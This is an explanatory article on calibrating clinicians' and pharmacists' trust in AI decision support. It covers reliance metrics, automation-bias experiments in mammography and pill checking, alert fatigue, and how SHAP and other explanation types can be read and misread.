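# Trust calibration in clinical decision support: unfamiliar explanation types and whether tutorials help

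## What is calibrated trust, and how is it measured?

A clinical decision support system is software that advises a doctor, nurse or pharmacist about a particular patient. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) traces the idea to the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s. Clinicians could follow the rules, which might check for drugs that interact badly or for a dose above some threshold. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from data, and users often cannot trace how the system produced its advice.

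Take the checking of cancer prescriptions. An oncologist prescribes a course of chemotherapy, and before anyone prepares the drugs a pharmacist or a second doctor checks the drug, the dose and the timing against the patient's record. An AI model processes the same record and marks the prescription "confirm" or "reject". The mark is only a recommendation, and the human checker decides. (A checker can also reject a "reject", which lets the prescription through. Below, "accept" and "reject" always refer to what the checker does with the recommendation.)

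The model will sometimes be wrong, so the checker has to decide when to follow it. Many systems try to help by displaying an explanation next to the mark, such as a list of the factors that weighed most or a similar past patient. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023) tested whether such explanations help in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, using clinical decision support as their test case. Many clinicians have never seen these explanations, and researchers have proposed short tutorials to help. But a tutorial that makes pharmacists like the tool more, or use it more, may have done harm. Judging a tutorial therefore requires a definition of good use of an imperfect tool and a way to measure it.

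### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

In *Trust in automation*, a review that AI research still draws on, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, which in the prescription case means accepting or rejecting the recommendation.

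According to Lee and See, beliefs about a system shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance as far as circumstances allow. A pharmacist may trust the tool but have no time to open it, or distrust it but accept its marks because forty prescriptions are waiting.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when their automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both problems in medicine. Clinicians override many medication alerts because the alerts are so frequent and unspecific, while radiologists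 who rely too heavily on computer-aided detection can read scans worse.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The goal is calibrated trust. Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Wong and colleagues plot actual trustworthiness on the horizontal axis and perceived trustworthiness on the vertical axis, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. A pharmacist who expects the prescription tool to be right 95 times in 100, when it is right 80 times, overtrusts it and is above the diagonal.

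Trust that matches a tool's capability on average can still be of little use with a given patient. Suppose the tool is right on 95% of routine prescriptions but on only 60% of those for patients with failing kidneys. A pharmacist whose trust hardly differs between the two groups has what Lee and See call poor resolution, where large differences in capability lead to only small differences in trust.

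Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to particular functions of a tool and to its capability at a particular time. With high functional specificity, a pharmacist trusts the tool's dose checks and its interaction checks to different degrees. With high temporal specificity, the pharmacist adjusts that trust as the tool's capability changes, for instance by trusting it less during a week when laboratory results reach it late.

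Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability both overall and in the case at hand. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) stress that calibrating trust is different from raising it, and cite an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan as an example. In that experiment, people tried to detect deception with the help of a model that was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time. Accuracy figures and explanations led participants to accept more of the model's advice, and their results improved. When a model is that much better than its users, almost anything that makes them accept more of its advice will improve their results. Participants also accepted more of the model's wrong advice, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that none of these additions calibrated trust.

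### Counting the errors

Each recommendation is right or wrong, and the checker accepts or rejects it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

The two kinds of error each have a rate, calculated within their own row:

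Over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ wrong recommendations shown

Under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ right recommendations shown

Over-reliance is an outcome, and automation bias is one of its possible causes. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement; *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. A pharmacist who accepts a wrong "confirm" for an overdose they would also have missed unaided has over-relied without automation bias. Karraz and Shahin describe a related problem, AI omission trust, in which clinicians treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe, though this is so far a hypothesis and not a measured effect. The problem does not arise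 with the prescription tool, which marks every case. If a tool only flagged problems, unflagged cases would have no advice to accept or reject, and the table would miss them.

Many studies report a simpler figure, the share of recommendations that users accept, but this share is not enough to measure calibrated trust. In a hypothetical example, two pharmacists each check 100 prescriptions with a tool that is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

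| | Pharmacist A | Pharmacist B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 4 | 16 |
| Overall agreement with the tool | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 20% |
| Correct final decisions | 92 | 68 |

Suppose two clinicians, A and B, each agree with 80% of the recommendations from a tool that is 80% accurate. A catches most of the tool's mistakes, but B accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, as someone choosing at random might. B would still look perfectly calibrated if we compared only the overall agreement rate with the tool's accuracy.

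Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the general relation for yes-or-no decisions. If a system is right 70% of the time and its user accepts 70% of its advice, anywhere from 40% to 100% of the final decisions can be correct. With the figures in the table, the range is 60% to 100%. They also show that a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong will, on average, do no better than the system alone. For example, someone who accepted every recommendation without checking would get 80 prescriptions right, twelve more than B, though their over-reliance rate would be 100%. General suspicion does not help either. A pharmacist who accepts fewer than 60 of these 100 recommendations cannot beat the tool, even with well-chosen rejections, because they would have to reject too much correct advice.

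Accuracy alone can also mislead, since it may rise merely because people accept more advice from a good system. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI system that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw what the system concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more often, although the agreement carried no information because the system was set up to be right in 75% of cases whether its sources agreed or not. The combined score for appropriate reliance rose, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Participants had become more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad, which became clear only when Mishra and colleagues split the outcomes by whether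 the advice was correct.

### Before and after the advice

When a pharmacist accepts a correct recommendation, the four-way table doesn't show whether the advice changed the pharmacist's mind or only confirmed a decision already made. To distinguish these cases, researchers use the judge-advisor system, a procedure from the study of human advisers in which participants give an answer, see the advice, and answer again.

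Where the answer is a number, such as a dose, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final answer − initial answer| ÷ |advice − initial answer|

A pharmacist who first thinks of 100 mg, sees a recommendation of 80 mg and settles on 85 mg has moved 15 mg of the 20 mg towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of zero means the advice had no effect, and a weight of one means the pharmacist adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the first answer already equals the advice. It also measures only influence, so the weight would still be 0.75 if 100 mg was the right dose and the advice made the decision worse.

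For choices such as "confirm" or "reject", Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a pair of measures that do take account of correctness:

Relative AI reliance = times the user switched to right advice ÷ times the user was first wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = times the user kept a right answer ÷ times the user was first right and the advice was wrong

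Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the user's first answer matches the advice, because if the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the system or on themselves.

Suppose pharmacist B had written down an answer before seeing each mark. Of the 80 prescriptions on which the tool was right, B first got 56 right and 24 wrong, then switched to the tool's answer in 8 of those 24, so relative AI reliance is 33%. Of the 20 on which the tool was wrong, B first got 10 right and kept 4 of those answers, so relative self-reliance is 40%. Of B's 16 wrong acceptances, 6 were right answers that B gave up after seeing the advice, and 10 were mistakes B had already made. All 16 are equally bad for the patients, but only the 6 can be attributed to the advice.

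One cannot compare percentages from different papers without checking the denominators. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreement on which measures to use. Their formula for over-reliance divides the number of right answers changed to wrong ones by the number of all cases in which user and system first disagreed. On that formula, B's over-reliance is 6 out of 34, or 18%, whereas the rate defined above gives 80%.

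Both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, are needed because one can improve while the other worsens. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than participants who saw only the features behind the advice, but lower relative self-reliance than participants who got no explanation. Reporting only relative AI reliance would have made the examples look like a success.

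Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a before-and-after design. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people in such experiments may cling to their first answer because they have committed to it, and that much real work includes no independent first answer, since the recommendation is on the screen from the start. The participants in twenty of the 22 experiments were lay people or crowd workers, so pharmacists might score differently.

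### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

People's reports of how much they trust a system are a poor guide to what they do, although many studies use them and they are far easier to collect than observations of behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

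Reported trust and reliance differ partly because other factors also influence reliance, including workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system (Lee and See). Schoeffer and colleagues even say that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. They also differ because users usually rate the whole system on a questionnaire but decide whether to rely on it case by case. A single rating can't show whether someone trusted the right recommendations and doubted the wrong ones.

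Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows that a trust questionnaire can miss a change in reliance. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the model. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, at the edge of statistical significance, and left relative self-reliance roughly where it was. Average trust on a seven-point scale was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it.

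Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated cannot show whether it is, because calibration depends on how their trust compares with the system's real performance. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system of their own choosing. Rehman had no data on how well those systems performed, so the survey measured only how well calibrated users believed their trust to be. Users who trusted their system more also believed their trust was better calibrated, but people who trust a system too much could be expected to answer the same way.

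## How do clinicians and pharmacists come to trust or distrust a system?

Pharmacists can trust the same tool for different reasons, which Lee and See sort into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system achieves, such as how often it is right. One pharmacist might trust a prescription checker because it caught two overdoses last month. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the task. Another pharmacist might trust the checker because it compares every dose with the patient's kidney function. Purpose is what the system's makers built it for and whether people are using it for that. A third pharmacist might trust the checker because the hospital's oncologists commissioned it for exactly these drugs.

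A new user has no record of the system's performance but often has a clear statement of its purpose. Lee and See point out that early trust can therefore rest on that purpose alone.

### Before the first case

Trust tends to start fairly high. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, asked 30 American pharmacists how willing they were to trust machines in general, before showing them an AI tool that checks pills. The average answer was 72 out of 100. Kim and colleagues think this may reflect the pharmacists' daily work with barcode scanners and pill counters. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked radiographers about an AI system for reading X-rays before they had seen any of its output. Students rated their trust at 4.1 out of 5 and qualified radiographers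 at 3.9. The system was right on 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

Such attitudes may matter less once people start using a tool. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) followed 50 pharmacists from case to case and found that general willingness to trust machines did not predict how much their trust in the tool rose or fell.

Users who cannot test a system themselves have to rely on whether someone else has tested it, and they can easily be wrong about that. Hundreds of American hospitals ran the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A clinician could reasonably have assumed that so many hospitals would not run an untested model. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the eventual independent test, which covered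 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out these error rates themselves.

Warning users that a system is unreliable may not keep them from trusting it too much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice despite such a warning.

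It is also unclear whether clinicians treat advice from a machine differently from advice from a colleague. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. But in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion on a mammogram was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from an AI system rather than a human. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, so some of this advantage may have come from a general distrust of the AI.

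### Ten right suggestions, then a mixture

A user's first few cases are a small sample of a system's performance, so they may make the system look more accurate than it is. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) created this situation deliberately in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

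| Radiologists | Number | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so anyone watching them work with a good system would have seen little difference in skill. They differed when the suggestions were wrong, though even the best group then got fewer than half the grades right. The five radiologists in that group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

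These figures are not over-reliance rates, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong grade. The radiologists also did not grade the mammograms unaided, so they might have made some of the errors anyway. Sánchez adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Since every radiologist began with the ten right suggestions, the experiment cannot show how much the good start contributed. It does show that radiologists with long experience can still over-rely substantially on a system that starts well.

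### How far does skill protect?

In some later studies, wrong AI advice hardly affected the most skilled readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. On some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

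Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar gap among trainee radiologists. Twenty trainees read written reports on 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Ten were early in their training, and ten were advanced and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The early group chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound, but in only 45.3% when it was badly wrong. The advanced group's results barely changed, from 90.7% with sound estimates to 89.3% with badly wrong ones.

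The trainees also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced group's median rating was 5 for sound estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while the early group's medians were 4 and 3. In Lee and See's terms, the advanced group's trust had much better resolution. Presumably they knew enough to estimate the risk themselves and notice when the AI's figure made no sense, while the early group had less to compare it with.

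The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study fit this pattern less closely. Fifty-four students and 40 qualified radiographers each judged three examinations chosen at random from the 21, first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, then with its diagnosis. On examinations where the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. Students said the diagnosis had changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. This suggests that experience protects against being misled by the AI, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant, and many participants used their phones, which are poorly suited to finding fractures.

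Trust fell in both groups by 0.7 points, to 3.4 among students and 3.2 among the qualified. Rainey and colleagues never told them which answers were right, so they had only their own reading of the X-rays to judge the system by. (Sixteen of the 94 gave no final rating, and if they were the keener ones, this would account for part of the fall.)

In these studies, the system mostly showed readers something they could check. Cancers that a system fails to mark are harder to guard against. Sánchez reports on an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The study is small and its designers deliberately included many AI errors, but the readers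 were qualified and missed cancers they could find unaided. Karraz and Shahin predicted this pattern, which they called AI omission trust.

All this concerns skill at the clinical task, which is different from training in AI. In one trial, doctors who had received AI training were still misled.

### Pharmacists checking pills

Before a medicine leaves the pharmacy, a pharmacist checks that the pills in the bottle match the label. This is simpler than the prescription screening that Naiseh and colleagues studied, but Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) estimate that it takes 30% to 48% of pharmacists' time. They tested whether AI could help in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Their 30 pharmacists are the same ones whose trust Kim and colleagues measured in 2025.

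Each pharmacist compared 200 photographs of filled bottles with reference photographs, and either passed each bottle or sent it back. An AI model helped them with 100 of the bottles. Half the pharmacists saw four boxes, for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line, and four green boxes meant the AI advised passing the bottle. The other half also saw a histogram, which showed how probable the identification was according to each of the model's 50 predictions for that photograph. One tall green bar meant the predictions agreed with high confidence, and a spread of colours meant the model's uncertainty was high.

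The model normally identifies more than 98% of pills correctly. The researchers chose many photographs it had got wrong, so that its advice in the experiment was right for only 82 of the 100 bottles. It advised passing 2 of the 24 misfilled bottles and sending back 16 of the 76 correctly filled ones. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| | No AI | Boxes only | Boxes and histogram |
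|---|---|---|---|
| Good bottle, AI advises passing it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Good bottle, AI advises sending it back | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Misfilled bottle, AI advises sending it back | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Misfilled bottle, AI advises passing it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The first column has only two values because without AI there is no advice to separate the cases by. Its values also come from a different set of photographs, so comparisons with the other columns are rough.

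Wrong advice made pharmacists less accurate. Working alone, they passed 94.6% of good bottles, but with the boxes they passed only 81.2% of the good bottles that the AI told them to send back. The histogram reduced this effect. Converting the percentages back into decisions gives an over-reliance rate of about 19% with the boxes alone and about 14% with the histogram. But pharmacists with the histogram also rejected more of the good advice, which raised the under-reliance rate from about 3% to about 5%. Overall, they made slightly fewer correct decisions with the histogram (93.1%) than with the boxes alone (94.2%).

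With the histogram, pharmacists let through about 18 of 360 misfilled bottles, compared with about 34 with the boxes alone. They also sent back more good bottles, about 86 of 1,140 compared with about 52. Lester and colleagues judge this trade-off worthwhile because a needless second look does less harm than the wrong drug. That seems right for this task. They also conclude that the histogram protects against advice to pass a misfilled bottle, but there is little evidence for this. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is a difference of two correct decisions, 25 compared with 23.

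Showing uncertainty did not slow the pharmacists down. Average decision times ranged from 4.8 to 7.6 seconds with the histogram, depending on the type of case, and from 5.1 to 9.3 seconds with the boxes alone. Pharmacists with the histogram were faster than those working unaided, except when the AI wrongly advised sending a bottle back. The boxes alone saved no time in any type of case. However, each group had 15 people, and the histogram group happened to be about seven years younger on average, which could explain part of the difference.

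Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked the same pharmacists' eye movements in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*. In about 42% of the trials with AI, the pharmacists looked at the boxes before either photograph. They still spent most of their time on the photograph of the filled bottle, and looked at it for longer when the advice was wrong (a median of 1.30 seconds) than when it was right (0.81 seconds). Tsai and colleagues take this as support for automation bias. It could equally mean that the pharmacists noticed a conflict and checked it, or that these pills were harder to tell apart, since the wrong advice came from photographs the model had misclassified.

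### Trust learned through use

After each bottle, the pharmacists found out whether their decision had been right and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100, so Kim and colleagues could track trust case by case. In both their experiments, trust fell more after an error than it rose after a correct prediction. In the 2026 experiment, the average change was about 3 points after correct AI predictions and about 16 after wrong ones. The changes shrank over the session, which suggests that pharmacists were settling on a view of the tool. Kim and colleagues had again lowered the model's accuracy, to about 79%. They note that errors from a better system would be rarer and more surprising, so trust might change differently.

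In the 2025 experiment, trust ended higher among the pharmacists with the histogram, but the evidence for this is thin. The difference was significant only because Kim and colleagues had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test, and average trust over the whole session did not differ significantly. When the AI advised passing a misfilled bottle, trust fell further in the histogram group, perhaps because the histogram had shown the model to be confident. When the AI correctly advised sending a misfilled bottle back, trust rose among pharmacists who saw only the boxes but fell among those with the histogram. The histogram showed a wide spread for 16 of these 22 bottles. The pharmacists seem to have trusted the AI less because it was unsure, even though it was right and its uncertainty was a good reason to look again.

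Users respond to what they infer from a display about the system's competence, and they have to learn how to interpret an unfamiliar one. One pharmacist was sceptical at first because the histogram was new, but said "as I got more examples of it, my trust built up quickly". Another thought the histogram would be too much for people less comfortable with statistics. All the pharmacists had watched a video explaining the AI display before they started.

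Interviews with clinicians point to similar influences on trust. The medical and AI experts interviewed for *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2024) named how understandable a system seems, its technical competence and its reliability, along with factors related to the user and the setting. In Lee and See's scheme, understandability is process, while competence and reliability are performance. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) adds familiarity, drawing on earlier research. It also describes a study of tools for diagnosing rare diseases, in which people separated trust in the technology's accuracy from trust among patients, clinicians and developers. Lester and colleagues cite interviews in which pathologists wanted to know an AI system's training, strengths and weaknesses, as they would a colleague's, so that they could judge how much weight to give its second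 opinion.

Interviews can show what clinicians believe affects their trust, but not whether that trust is deserved. Familiarity with a tool, for example, gives a user more evidence about it only if the user finds out about its errors. Users found out within seconds in the pill experiments, but a pharmacist may learn of a wrong drug weeks later or never, and so can become very familiar with a tool without learning where it fails.

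### How alerts teach people to dismiss advice

Clinicians and pharmacists can also learn to distrust a system by using it. Many prescribing and dispensing systems raise an alert whenever two drugs on a list appear together, even if the dose is low or the patient has taken both for years. Wong and colleagues noted that clinicians override many of these alerts. Clinicians may also develop alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts with little or no reading.

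The habit is a reasonable response to frequent false alerts. The sepsis model's alerts are false 88% of the time, so a clinician who dismissed every one unread would usually be right and would save the time it takes to check them. But the other 12% concern patients with sepsis. Reading a false alert takes up the clinician's time immediately, while the harm from dismissing a true one falls on the patient, and the clinician may never connect that harm to the dismissed alert.

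Even a very accurate system can produce many false alerts if the problem it looks for is rare. According to Lester and colleagues, the average American community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, with dispensing errors in about 1.5% of them. Suppose that 1.5% of the bottles there are misfilled, and that a pill checker correctly classifies 98.5% of both good and misfilled bottles. It would flag about 18 misfilled bottles and 18 good ones a week, so half of its warnings would be false. In the experiment, the AI was much less accurate, but 24% of the bottles were misfilled, and 22 of its 38 warnings were true.

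The user's own skill makes the problem worse. In one part of their 2026 experiment, Kim and colleagues had the AI interrupt pharmacists only when it disagreed with their decisions. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but about four in five of the interruptions they analysed were mistaken, because the pharmacist was usually right when the two disagreed. Kim and colleagues warn that frequent false interruptions could make pharmacists too sceptical to benefit from the tool.

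A single false alarm reduces trust less than a single missed error. In the 2025 experiment, trust fell further when the AI advised passing a misfilled bottle than when it advised sending back a good one, and one pharmacist was content for the AI to be "a cautionary tool". This result alone is a poor reason to design systems that warn too often, because the pharmacists met 16 false alarms in an hour, with no queue at the counter and no other software interrupting them. Kim and colleagues expect that false alarms in real work would add to workload and fatigue, and so to errors.

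Clinicians who habitually dismiss one system's warnings may also dismiss another's. A pharmacist who has spent years clicking past drug-interaction warnings may do the same with those of a new AI model, even if the new warnings are right far more often. In Lee and See's terms, this distrust lacks functional specificity, because the pharmacist distrusts warnings in general rather than the particular function that gave reason for distrust.

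## What types of explanation are there, and what must a reader know to use each?

Suppose the prescription tool marks a course of chemotherapy "reject" for a patient with 60 billion platelets per litre of blood. Platelets are cell fragments that help blood clot, and chemotherapy lowers their number. The tool would have marked the same prescription "confirm" if the patient had had 75 billion per litre.

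This example comes from Naiseh's doctoral thesis, *C-XAI* (2021). Naiseh reviewed 190 papers on explaining machine-learning models and sorted the methods that work with any model into five types. The table applies each type to the prescription, using hypothetical figures for a model that gives every prescription a risk score and marks it "reject" if the score is above 50. This patient's score is 53.

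| Type | What the pharmacist might see | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Local factor weights | Platelet count +30, neutrophil count +5, age −2 | Why this recommendation? |
| Global factor weights | Platelet count 12, neutrophil count 3, age 2 | What matters to the model in general? |
| Counterfactual | With a platelet count of 75 or more, the mark would have been "confirm" | What would have changed the recommendation? |
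| Example-based | The record of a similar patient whose prescription the tool also marked "reject" | In what other cases does this happen? |
| Confidence score | Certainty: 60% | How sure is the model? |

### Local factor weights

A local explanation concerns one recommendation. It can take the form of a rule or a small decision tree, but in medicine it is often a bar chart of factor weights. A popular way to calculate the bars is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. They treat an explanation as a second, simpler model that approximates the first:

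g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₘz′ₘ

Each z′ is 1 if the factor is known and 0 if it is not. The base value, φ₀, is the model's average output, which is the best guess for a patient when nothing is known about them. Each other φ is the weight of one factor. When all the factors are known, the base value and the weights must add up exactly to the model's output for this patient.

If the model is linear and its factors are independent of each other, a factor's weight is its points per unit multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value.

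| Factor | Points per unit | This patient | Average patient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet count | −0.2 | 60 | 210 | −0.2 × (60 − 210) = +30 |
| Neutrophil count (white blood cells that fight infection) | −2 | 1.5 | 4 | −2 × (1.5 − 4) = +5 |
| Age | +0.2 | 50 | 60 | 0.2 × (50 − 60) = −2 |

The total is 20 + 30 + 5 − 2 = 53, the patient's score.

In most modern models the factors interact, so their effects cannot be separated this neatly. Suppose that in another model a low platelet count alone adds 10 points and a blood-thinning drug alone adds 4, but both together add 30. If the platelet count is added first, it gets 10 points and the drug gets the remaining 20. If the drug is added first, it gets 4 and the platelet count gets 26. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives 18 points to the platelet count and 12 to the drug. These averages, called Shapley values, come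 from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive method satisfies three conditions at once: the weights add up to the output, a missing factor gets no weight, and a factor's weight never falls when the model changes so that the factor contributes more.

A pharmacist therefore has to know that every bar shows a comparison with an average, and which patients that average comes from. If the tool's makers had compared this patient only with others on chemotherapy, whose average platelet count might be 110, the platelet weight would fall from 30 to 10 and the base value would rise from 20 to 40, even though the patient and the model were the same. In a real example from the textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, a model classifies a penguin as male, and body weight emerges as the reason only when the penguin is compared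 with others of its species.

The units are unfamiliar too. One clinician interviewed by Haas and colleagues said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation cleared up the confusion about labels and units, and most participants then found the chart intuitive. Some asked for normal ranges, because a bar does not show whether the patient's value is abnormal.

Even a pharmacist who knows the units can misread the chart in several ways. The platelet bar is 30 points long, which makes the recommendation look secure, but this patient is only 3 points over the limit. A positive weight doesn't mean that the value is too high, or that raising it would raise the score. If a model has learned that low potassium is dangerous, a patient with very low potassium will have a positive bar labelled "potassium", and giving them potassium would lower the score. Some displays convert the weights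 into percentages, which are easy to mistake for probabilities. The platelet bar might read "81%" because it accounts for 30 of the 37 points in the three bars, ignoring signs.

The chart also has no bar for anything the model never received. For example, it won't show that the patient had a heavy nosebleed this morning if the record has no field for nosebleeds.

### Why a weight is not a cause

A low platelet count is a good clinical reason to delay chemotherapy, but SHAP would give it a large weight in any model that used it heavily, whether or not that use was justified.

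A rule can match the data and still be unsafe to act on, as a project from the mid-1990s shows. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. According to *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017), one of their models learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. They died less often because of the care they got, and they would have lost that care if a hospital had relied on the model and sent them home.

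SHAP applied to such a model would show a bar for asthma that lowers the predicted risk. The bar would be an accurate description of the model and dangerous medical advice. (It could still be useful, since a doctor who saw it might realise that something was wrong. The researchers found the pattern because the rule was readable, and they chose a simpler model over the more accurate neural networks, whose workings they could not inspect in the same way.)

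With real patients nobody knows every true cause, so it is hard to measure how misleading the weights are. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's own documentation, avoids this problem by simulating customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. The simulation gave advertising no effect on renewals, but SHAP still ranked it among the three most important factors. The simulated company spent more on advertising to customers who used the product heavily or had recently upgraded, and those customers renewed more often. The model therefore used advertising as a stand-in for the factors that did affect renewals. Similarly, when two blood tests rise and fall together, a clinical model can give most of the weight to the one with no effect on the patient's outcome.

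Papers on clinical models now sometimes warn readers not to read a feature's weight as a causal effect. For example, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a paper on predicting live births after fertility treatment, cautions that a high weight for embryo quality is not evidence that improving it would raise the chance of a birth.

### When two methods disagree

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it seems reasonable to the reader. The asthma bar is faithful but implausible, and other explanations can be plausible but unfaithful.

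SHAP weights are faithful in one narrow respect, because they add up to the output, but the same total could be divided in many ways. To simulate a missing factor, the software usually fills in values from other patients. This can produce combinations that never occur, such as a man's record with a positive pregnancy test, so the weights depend partly on how the model handles impossible patients. Another common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered versions of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Its weights need not add up to the output.

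Different methods often give different reasons for the same recommendation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median correlation between the methods' rankings of the factors was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They argue that every method depends on choices such as the reference group, and that the question of which explanation is correct is usually a question of which assumptions one prefers.

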